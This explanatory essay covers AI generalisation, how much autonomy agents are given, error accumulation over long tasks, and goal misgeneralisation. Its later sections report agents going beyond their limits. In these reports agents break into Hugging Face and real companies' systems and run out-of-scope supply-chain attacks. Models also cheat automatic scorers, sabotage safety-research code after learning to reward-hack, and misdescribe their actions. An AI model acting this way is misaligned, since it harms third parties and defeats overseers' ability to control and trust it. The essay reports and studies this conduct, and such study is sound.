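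Isaac Liao and Albert Gu went further with CompressARC, which starts from random weights and learns only from the puzzle it has to solve. Chollet and colleagues report that it has 76,000 weights, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. The score is low by current standards, but the network has no earlier training data to recall. Its designers did supply some knowledge by building symmetries into the network. Test-time training needs examples with known answers, which many real tasks lack.

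Continual learning would let a model accumulate such changes, as people do in a job. The main difficulty is that adjusting the weights for a new task can damage what they already store. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning caused less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning when both taught a new task equally well, and that it tended to find solutions that changed the model's behaviour less. This result makes continual learning more feasible, but it doesn't show that a model can go on learning for years. A model that changes during use may also stop behaving as it did when its developers tested it.

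### Does reasoning depend on coverage?

Chollet and colleagues think these methods widen the range of tasks AI systems can handle without removing the underlying limit. In January 2026, they wrote that AI systems could reliably automate a field if the pretraining data covered it well enough and the task gave feedback that a program could check. They added that reasoning models could adapt somewhat beyond their existing knowledge, but only within broadly familiar fields. ARC Prize (2025) called it strange that AI reasoning depends on knowledge when human reasoning does not.

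Human skill, like that of AI systems, depends on the range of situations covered in practice, so a sharp contrast between the two seems wrong to me. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon briefly showed people chess positions and asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. Masters did far better than beginners with positions from real games, but their advantage almost disappeared when the pieces were placed at random. The difference may be that people need less practice to become competent at something new.

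Bonial and colleagues argue that the prompt directs how a model extrapolates from its training data. They first published this account in May 2025 and kept its main claim in an October 2026 version. On this account, models can do more than repeat their training data. For example, models could interpret and use the phrase "winking at pringles" after one example that defined it as indulging in frivolity. But the researchers also cite a finding that models become worse at continuing simple patterns when the symbols are rare in the training data. If models had learned a fully general copying procedure, the rarity of the symbols shouldn't matter.

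The opposing view is that a network trained on enough different tasks will learn general methods for solving new ones, much as Raventós's networks did. Its supporters can accept that coverage matters for small models and narrow training. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft made an early case for this view in 2023, when they described "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. The results of 2026 are much better evidence, because working out the hidden rules in ARC-AGI-3 and writing a proof that combines methods from distant parts of mathematics both require more than looking up a similar case.

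Several prominent researchers hold positions between or outside these two:

- **François Chollet.** His textbook with Watson compares deep-learning models to a static database and claims that they are helpless against new problems, however simple. The authors want to combine deep learning with explicit, program-like reasoning. But his January report already credited reasoning models with some ability to adapt, and in September the ARC Prize Foundation described GPT-6 Astra's results as meaningful progress towards generalisation. The claim in the textbook is no longer tenable for the best systems. The claim in the report, that they need coverage of the broader field, may still be right.
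- **Ilya Sutskever.** The OpenAI co-founder argued in 2023 that predicting text well enough requires understanding what produced it. In November 2025, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and people to one who does nearly as well after 100. He still expected AI to surpass people, but thought this would take new research as well as larger models. Astra's game scores don't answer his complaint, because outsiders don't know how much practice it had.
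- **Yann LeCun.** He has long argued that language models are the wrong route to human-level intelligence because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves. In late 2025, he left Meta to found a company that builds "world models", which learn to predict what will happen in an environment. Success in grid games and mathematics is weak evidence against him, since neither involves friction, weight or incomplete views of a scene.

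### Findings that would count against each side

Bonial and colleagues say their account would be incomplete if a model could still apply what it knows when the prompt explicitly rules out the familiar answers from training. But the test is difficult to run on the strongest systems because the researchers exclude agents and models with tools. Either side could also explain any result afterwards. A critic can suppose that a model succeeded because its training data contained something relevant, while a supporter can say that a model failed because its training wasn't broad enough.

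A better experiment would choose the training data in advance and leave out an entire field, such as chess and every similar board game. Researchers could then teach the trained model the rules and let it play. If it improved about as fast as a human beginner, that would be strong evidence against the claim that reasoning in a field requires training data from that field. If adding more unrelated material did not make the model learn faster, that would count against the claim that broader training data produces general ability. The experiment would be expensive with a large model, and researchers would also have to remove disguised traces of the field, which are hard to find.

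ARC-AGI-4 will provide a test that is easier to run when it appears. On ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, scores started near zero and rose steeply only after developers knew the format. This fits the coverage view, although the plain harness may have lowered the early ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the later models were better in many other ways. If models finished before ARC-AGI-4 is announced do well on it from the first day, the coverage view will be much harder to defend. If they start near zero and catch up only after months of practice on similar tasks, it will be harder to argue that broad training has already produced general problem-solving.

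## What separates a tool from an autonomous agent, and why does novelty matter more for the agent?

The harm caused by a gap in a system's coverage depends on how people use the system. Suppose a model misreads an unusual tax form. If an accountant asks it one question about the form, she gets one bad answer and may well spot it. If she tells it to file returns for 200 clients overnight, the same gap can produce 200 bad returns before anyone looks.

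A tool-like system answers or acts only when asked, while a person chooses each next step. An autonomous agent chooses its own sequence of actions towards a goal over many steps. The underlying model can be identical, but the two differ in who chooses the next step, who can notice an error, and who can stop the process.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have graded autonomy for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for the remote control of undersea equipment. The car industry has a similar scale for automated driving. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role. It illustrates the scale with one agent and one request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

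1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does most of it. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a page when asked.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide up the tasks. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and asks for advice. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
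4. **Approver.** The agent asks only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer.** The agent makes every decision. The user can read its activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at level 1, OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator at level 2, the programming agent Devin at level 4 and The AI Scientist, which carries out research and writes it up, at level 5. Three common kinds of system would fit the scale roughly as follows.

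| System | Who chooses the next step | Who can notice an error | Who can stop it | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | The user, with each message | The user, who reads each answer | The user, by ignoring the answer | 1 |
| Coding assistant that asks before risky commands | The assistant, between approvals | Automatic tests, then the user | The user, by refusing or interrupting | 4 |
| Unattended research agent | The agent | The agent, or whoever reads the finished report | Whoever holds the off-switch | 5 |

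The level in the middle row depends on the settings. A coding assistant that only completes the line a programmer is typing belongs at level 1. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as the developer's decision, separate from the system's ability. An earlier scale by Morris and colleagues links higher autonomy to greater ability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). The two views are compatible, since ability limits how much autonomy is sensible and the developer decides how much to give the system.

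*Defining AI Agents* also reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, even though The AI Scientist is placed at level 5. This apparent contradiction comes mostly from different definitions. One of the scales the paper compares reserves "full autonomy" for a system that performs all tasks without oversight, while level 5 requires only that the user has no part in the task at hand.

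### The debate about tool AI

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that people worried about advanced AI had overlooked the safer option of building tools. His example in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another.

Karnofsky described tools and agents as two sets of instructions with the same first step, which is to calculate the action that would maximise some quantity, given the data. A tool then explains the calculation to a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. If programmers can separate calculating the action from carrying it out, they can leave out the second step, and he thought that even a very advanced AI would be extremely useful in this form.

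Karnofsky also answered the objection that a system has to act to collect data. He replied that a tool could treat its data as fixed and openly recommend collecting more. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He thought such a person would ignore safety theory too, so he favoured security measures to stop them.

The separation he described exists in language models. A model only produces text, and the harness turns the text into actions, so a developer can remove the harness. Google Maps scores routes by distance and traffic, which a user can understand, but a language model's reasons for preferring an answer are much harder to inspect. Having a person approve the answer provides little protection if they can't judge it.

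The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 with *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. His first argument is economic. If a person's checks take up a share *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times as fast. A trading program whose human supervisor accounts for half the delay can therefore become at most twice as fast. Human involvement may also start to do more harm than good. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, Gwern writes that by about 2007 the people's mistakes increasingly decided games. Customers also mostly want results, just as someone who asks for directions usually wants to arrive.

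His second argument is that agents will think better as well as act better, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to spend on a question. An agent that takes no actions is a tool, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool. This argument is sound for the best achievable performance, provided the agent learns when not to act, but it doesn't show that agents are safe. The freedom to act also allows worse outcomes, just as an investor who may buy anything can lose far more than one who may only buy government bonds.

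In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questioned whether advanced AI had to be a single agent. In his model, AI development produces a growing collection of services, such as translation, engineering design and the development of new services. Agents are one type of product among many. Drexler accepted that much of AI research could be automated quickly, but argued that competition gives people little reason to hand over strategic decisions, and that human oversight of a design adds value as well as taking time.

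The services model describes part of what has happened since. A person can use one language model for translation, programming or advice, and people still chose the mathematical problems that AI systems solved in 2026. But companies also sell agents that carry out long tasks, as Gwern expected. We can't tell from either argument how far this will go, because human checks are a much greater burden in some jobs than in others. For example, a few minutes' delay is ruinous in high-speed trading but hardly matters when designing a bridge.

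*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, returns to the idea of a non-agent. Their "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain data and answer questions with estimates of its own uncertainty, but would pursue no goals in the world. It could help human researchers, or serve as a guardrail that judges an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. The second use assumes that other people will build agents. Agents most need checking in unfamiliar situations, so the guardrail's predictions and uncertainty estimates would have to be reliable there too.

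### An error changes what the agent meets next

A tool's wrong answer goes to a person, who may correct it before it affects anything else. An agent that makes a wrong move has to continue from the situation it created.

Suppose a program learns to steer a car from recordings of a good driver. The recordings show the road from the middle of the lane, because good drivers stay there. A small steering error takes the car towards the edge, where the view is unlike nearly everything in training. That unfamiliar view makes another error more likely, which takes the car even further from the middle.

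Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell worked out how bad this can get in 2010. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step in familiar conditions, and *T* the number of steps. If errors had no effect on later steps, the program would make about ε*T* of them. In the worst case, the first error puts it somewhere it has never been and it gets every later step wrong. The expected number of wrong steps is then

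$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\leq\; \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}.$$

With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the program would make one error on average in the first case and about 37 in the second. The upper limit in the second case grows with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of the task can roughly quadruple the errors.

Ross and Bagnell, with Geoffrey Gordon, later proposed to remedy this by letting the program drive and having an expert say what it should have done in the situations it got into. Reinforcement learning has a similar advantage over imitation, because the model practises in situations its own actions produced. This helps only with the kinds of situation that come up during training.

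In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated a related problem in language models with a very easy task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most of the models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of the first group, Qwen3-32B, got fewer than half of its runs entirely right after 15 turns.

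The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, to control how many were wrong. The more errors in the record, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Larger models performed better with a long record, but errors in it still made them less accurate. This is likely because models learn to continue text in the pattern it has followed so far, so another mistake is a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes.

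The Qwen3 models no longer showed this effect when they reasoned before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, so the effect may be less of a problem for current reasoning models. Reasoning doesn't remove the other kind of error, where the agent has changed something outside its context window. A model can ignore an earlier wrong total, but that doesn't help if it needs a file it has deleted.

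### Sixty-nine steps

As in the Tower of Hanoi, small errors add up over a long task even if they never make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues calculate how long a task an agent can then complete. If it gets each step right with probability *p* and any error is fatal, its chance of completing *H* steps is $p^H$, so the length it can complete with a success rate of *s* is

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

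| Success per step | Steps at which half of runs have failed | Steps at which a fifth of runs have failed |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

An improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy per step is hard to see on a test of single questions, but it lets a model complete tasks ten times as long. In another experiment, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. By the formula, that fivefold difference corresponds to success rates per step of about 99.99% and 99.95%.

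The chance of meeting an unfamiliar situation also grows with the number of steps. If one step in 200 presents something the system's training didn't cover, a person using the system as a tool will occasionally encounter such a step. An agent that takes 100 steps has a 39% chance of encountering at least one in each run, possibly with nobody watching.

### How long a task can an agent complete?

Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so the research organisation METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. It doesn't measure how long the agent itself takes. In the original 2025 study, Thomas Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, and estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 15 minutes.

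Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that a single number could explain such results. In his model, an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute that a person would need. Its success rate then falls with the length of the task as radioactive material decays, and its 50% horizon $T_{50}$ is its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}, \qquad \frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.322.$$

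If the agent has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Ord thought this pattern would arise if tasks consisted of many subtasks and failing any one of them meant failing the whole task. He took it as a sign that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, close to the measured 15. Its prediction for Claude Opus 4.5 is much less accurate. On its original set of tasks, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes. METR's estimate was 27 minutes, which means the agent fails about one time in five on tasks of that length. The 50% estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, but the mismatch is large.

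### Does the risk of failure change during a task?

In February 2026, Ord gave up the constant rate. The post *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a curve that allows the rate to change:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^k},$$

where *c* sets the scale. If *k* is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if *k* is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. A value of 0.6 would give Opus 4.5 an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, which is nearer to 27 but still too high. Ord was puzzled by this model too, and suspected noise in the data.

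*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a falling failure rate doesn't mean an agent can be left alone once it has got through the difficult beginning of a task. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The failure rate is constant within every task, but pooling the tasks gives a falling rate. In the pooled data, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour and only 7% of those still going fail in the eleventh, because by then almost all the surviving attempts are at easy tasks.

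Zhao's way round the problem is to run each task more than once. If the failure rate follows Hamilton's type of curve within each task, then under certain assumptions the chance of succeeding in both of two runs is

$$P_2(t) = S(2^{1/k}\,t).$$

If an agent's failure rate is constant, it is as likely to succeed at two one-hour tasks in a row as at one two-hour task. If doubling the length lowers its chance of success by more than this, the failure rate rises during a task. Zhao found no evidence of a falling rate in METR's repeated runs. For the five strongest models in the older data, the estimates pointed to a rising rate. In the newer data, the main analysis also pointed to a rising rate for nine of the ten strongest models, but it did so for none of them when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on. The rising estimates may also mean only that tasks get harder for AI faster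 than they get longer for people. To find out, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

Zhao also cites a finding that is more directly about novelty. Nguyen and Fithian looked at models' repeated attempts at METR's tasks and found that in 83% of the sets, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If the results had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. The outcome therefore seems to depend largely on the task, as one would expect if a model lacks something that particular tasks require. If random slips were the main cause of failure, the same model should often pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The accumulation of errors over many steps is therefore only part of the explanation, and running the agent again will often not help.

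### What recovery changes

The formula for 69 steps assumes that any error makes the run fail, but agents can notice mistakes and correct them. If an agent makes an error at 1% of steps and repairs nine out of ten before they do harm, only 0.1% of steps leave a harmful error. About half of its runs will then get past 693 steps. Better recovery can therefore help as much as a tenfold reduction in the error rate.

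People may be better than AI agents at repairing earlier mistakes, as Ord notes. In METR's data, about half of the human attempts succeeded on tasks lasting an hour and a half. If the failure rate were constant, about 6% would succeed at 12 hours, but more than 20% did. However, the data also mixes people of different ability, which produces the same pattern as mixing easy and hard tasks.

To recover from an error, an agent has to detect it and be able to reverse it, and novelty makes both harder. A programming agent can often detect an error because the code doesn't run, but Bhatia's 15-puzzle solver gave no sign of uncertainty when it went wrong. Reversing an error depends on what the agent has already done. A draft, for example, is easy to correct until the agent sends it to a customer. In an unfamiliar setting, an agent is less likely to identify which actions it can't undo.

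This is also why an off-switch offers less protection than it may seem to. In August 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in roughly 45 minutes. People could have stopped it, but first they had to understand what was happening.

### Longer horizons, on tidy tasks

METR's time horizons have grown quickly. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a revised set of tasks, gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. It considers figures above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its current tasks are long enough.

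There are other reasons to doubt that an agent with a 16-hour horizon can be left alone for two working days. A 50% success rate is far too low for most work, and nobody knows the task length at which agents reach 99%. Ord points out that two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20. METR's tasks are also unusually tidy. A program can score every one, no other agents are involved, and wasting resources carries little penalty.

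Kwa and colleagues tried to measure this last limitation. They rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation was novel, whether the environment changed during the task and whether mistakes were irreversible. The average score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, whereas they thought writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Agents did worse on the messier tasks than their length would predict. But performance improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks, so messiness seemed to delay the agents' progress without stopping it.

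In August 2025, METR studied what automatic scoring misses by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet a set of 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. The agent's code passed the projects' tests in 38% of cases, but none of it was ready to use. Even the code that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of a person's time, mostly because of missing documentation, weak tests or poor style. The model was already several months old, and later models program much better. Still, METR's main figures rely on automatic scoring, so they may count some results as successes that a person would reject.

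### Agents in charge of a business

Running a business is a harder test of autonomy than the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, a test where each project ends with work that a client can accept or reject. A business has no end point, so an agent running a shop has to deal every week with the consequences of the previous week's decisions.

Andon Labs, a company that tests agents, began with a simulated vending machine in early 2025. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived before it had. When it couldn't stock the machine, it concluded the business had failed and tried to close it. The simulation kept charging a daily fee of $2, which the model tried to report to the FBI as a crime. The first mistake was small, and waiting would have fixed it, but the model kept acting on its misunderstanding of the situation. A supervisor would have caught the problem on the first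 day.

Anthropic and Andon Labs then let Claude 3.7 Sonnet run a small real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It searched for suppliers, set prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop's funds fell from $1,000 to less than $800. The model sold metal cubes below cost, told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist, and gave Anthropic staff a discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When someone pointed this out, it announced it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

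A second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, went much better. The agent ran on newer models, kept proper records of stock and customers, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The newer models deserve some of the credit, but the company thought the procedures, added by people who had watched the first attempt fail, made a large difference. Unusual requests could still easily mislead the agent. It was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until someone mentioned that American law has banned such contracts since 1958.

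A version in the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal* did worse. Reporters persuaded it to give away its stock, it bought a PlayStation and a live fish, and it lost hundreds of dollars. The reporters were trying to make it fail, so the trial doesn't show how it would have done with ordinary customers, though any real shop will have a few customers who try the same thing.

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm run by an agent based on Google's Gemini and staffed by human baristas. According to the Associated Press, the agent ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because the agent forgot earlier orders once they dropped out of it. If a person had been placing the orders with advice from a chatbot, they would have seen the supplies piling up.

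None of these trials compared the agent with a human manager running a similar business, and new shops and cafés often lose money under people too. The losses are therefore weak evidence about how far agents are from matching a competent manager. The individual mistakes are more informative, because most were easy for a bystander to see and the agent carried on regardless.

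## Does an agent still pursue what was wanted when the situation is new?

The café agent that ordered 6,000 napkins was pursuing the intended goal, but badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes capability failures, in which a system in a new situation stops doing anything sensible, from goal misgeneralisation, in which it keeps its skills but pursues something other than the intended goal. The second kind of failure is like a courier driving expertly to an address the customer has left.

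### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, gets past enemies and obstacles, and picks up a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for picking up the coin. In every training level, the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. A program generated the levels, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves.

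The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dealt with the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

*CoinRun*, a 2023 paper on a possible remedy, repeated the experiment, and its agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. The paper also reports that a baseline agent got it in 55.50% of levels, because a character moving right often touches the coin by accident. The first score alone would therefore be a misleading sign of success, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at staying alive.

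Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the agent was heading for the end wall or just moving right. Their training method uses one network component to choose moves and another to estimate how much reward is still to come. The estimates were highest beside the wall, whether or not a coin was there. But when the researchers let the character pass through the wall, it went through and kept going right all 114 times it got there. The component that estimates reward had learned to value the wall instead of the coin, while the one that chooses moves had learned to go right.

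### Why the training data can't tell the goals apart

Let *R* be a reward for touching the coin and *R*′ a reward for reaching the end of the level. In the training levels, an agent that does one also does the other, so for any way of playing, π,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R \mid \pi] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[R' \mid \pi].$$

Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights according to the reward, and here the reward is the same whether the agent is seeking coins or just moving right. Training on a million more levels of this kind would make it a better player but no more likely to look for coins. Its goal depends on which of the two is easier for the network to learn, and an agent can keep moving right without recognising a coin.

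Sometimes it isn't even clear which goal is correct. In a maze game, researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Training had provided no evidence on whether colour or shape mattered, but the agent usually went for the gem (89% of the time, excluding runs where it had to cross the line to get there). In another game, the reward was for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. The agent learned to value the keys, which were only a means to that goal, so when keys became plentiful it went out of its way to collect them all, although it could use only half of them.

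More varied training can help. When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignores the coin still touches it in 55% of those levels, it loses less than 1% of the total reward (0.02 × 0.45 = 0.009), so even a weak signal can be enough. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could handle coins anywhere in the level. In the maze game, however, an agent trained to find cheese near one corner relied on the location until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. There is no general rule for how much variety is enough, and someone first has to realise what needs to vary.

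This problem differs from rewarding the wrong thing. The researchers rewarded the CoinRun agent for exactly what they wanted, and it scored badly on that reward once the coin moved. If they had mistakenly rewarded the agent for reaching the end, it would have scored well while ignoring the coin.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

A language model's training examples can similarly be consistent with more than one way of behaving in new situations. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies it with a security flaw that it doesn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance,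 the rate was about 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the researchers trained the model on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The educational version shows that insecure code alone wasn't responsible. Supplying flawed code for teaching is helpful in a way that giving it to an unsuspecting user is not. The original examples fit both a narrow lesson, to write insecure code, and a broader one, to harm users, and the model partly learned the broader one.

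Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect at rates of up to 40%, using bad medical advice among other things. Researchers at OpenAI found that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the damage, which suggests that such training doesn't erase a model's usual behaviour.

An experiment that Anthropic published in November 2025 more closely resembled how companies train agents. A model learned to cheat on programming tasks in which cheating earned a reward. It then misbehaved in other settings, and tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. When its training prompts said that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. None of these models fits the CoinRun definition exactly, because their training encouraged bad conduct from the start. But they show that a model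 can generalise from its training much more broadly than the examples require.

### Agents outside their limits in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the agents that first looked for ways to cheat had tasks that were unintentionally impossible.

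METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had reached an answer. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, so their conclusion about motive is less certain than their finding that the attack happened.

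The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, then tested GPT-6 Astra in simulations. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. Such attacks reach their targets through software the targets rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol completed one in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, and it warned that Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation.

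These percentages count only completed attacks, so they depend on ability as well as willingness. If both models had attempted an attack in 30% of runs, with Astra completing 97% of its attempts and Sol 21%, that would have produced these same percentages. Ability is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned activity more often.

OpenAI's own tests ranked the models the other way round. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's finding that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may stay within its limits in one kind of situation and not in another. A score of 0% is evidence only about situations like those in the test.

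OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become better at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits, and less reliable when it described what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on a trade-off. A model that persists when it meets an obstacle is more useful, but some obstacles are limits that people set on purpose.

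### Why did the agents leave their limits?

Possible explanations include faulty test set-ups, unclear instructions, training that rewarded shortcuts, and goals that generalised wrongly. Several may apply to the same incident.

Some agents reached real systems because of faulty set-ups. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. In July, AISI deliberately gave agents access to the open internet with some safety filters disabled, and they attacked real targets. The programmer Simon Willison found this "entirely unsurprising". But in AISI's later simulations, where no live systems were within reach, Astra still attacked targets outside its scope,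 so isolation would have limited the damage without changing that behaviour.

If unclear instructions cause the behaviour, clearer ones should stop it. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the record and added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead significantly less often. Unclear instructions are a weaker explanation for Astra, which still occasionally completed attacks on other targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed parts of the environment were in scope. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and then took it anyway, for example because it seemed harmless.

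A related excuse is that an agent mistook the real world for a simulation. Anthropic accepted this at first because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. It changed its view after testing Claude Mythos 5 much as Langosco's team tested the CoinRun agent, by changing the situation and watching what the system did. Stronger signs that the targets were real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued its task recklessly.

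The other two explanations concern training. If a shortcut passes the automatic check in reinforcement learning, the model learns to take shortcuts. The Decoder reports that all five models in another set of AISI tests cheated, in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. Goal misgeneralisation could produce the same behaviour even if training had never rewarded a shortcut. When tasks are solvable, an agent that aims to do the task as asked and one that aims to get a pass from the scorer can act the same way. An impossible task reveals the difference, as moving the coin did in CoinRun. METR's reading of the July attack fits an agent that had learned to satisfy the scorer.

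Telling these explanations apart requires checking whether training rewarded similar conduct. Anthropic looked for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found examples of it in the model's reinforcement-learning records, but they did not become more common as training went on. This is evidence against the simple explanation that rewards taught the model to reason that way, though Anthropic couldn't identify a single root cause. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations that would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs. If training rewarded shortcuts, developers need to fix the checks, but if the goal generalised wrongly, better checks on the same tasks won't be enough. Training would then need to include situations in which the intended goal and its substitute lead to different actions.

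### Why better handling of novelty can make this worse

A CoinRun agent that heads for the wrong place needs skill to get there, because a clumsy one soon falls into a pit. Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation may be more dangerous than a capability failure because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about very bad outcomes.

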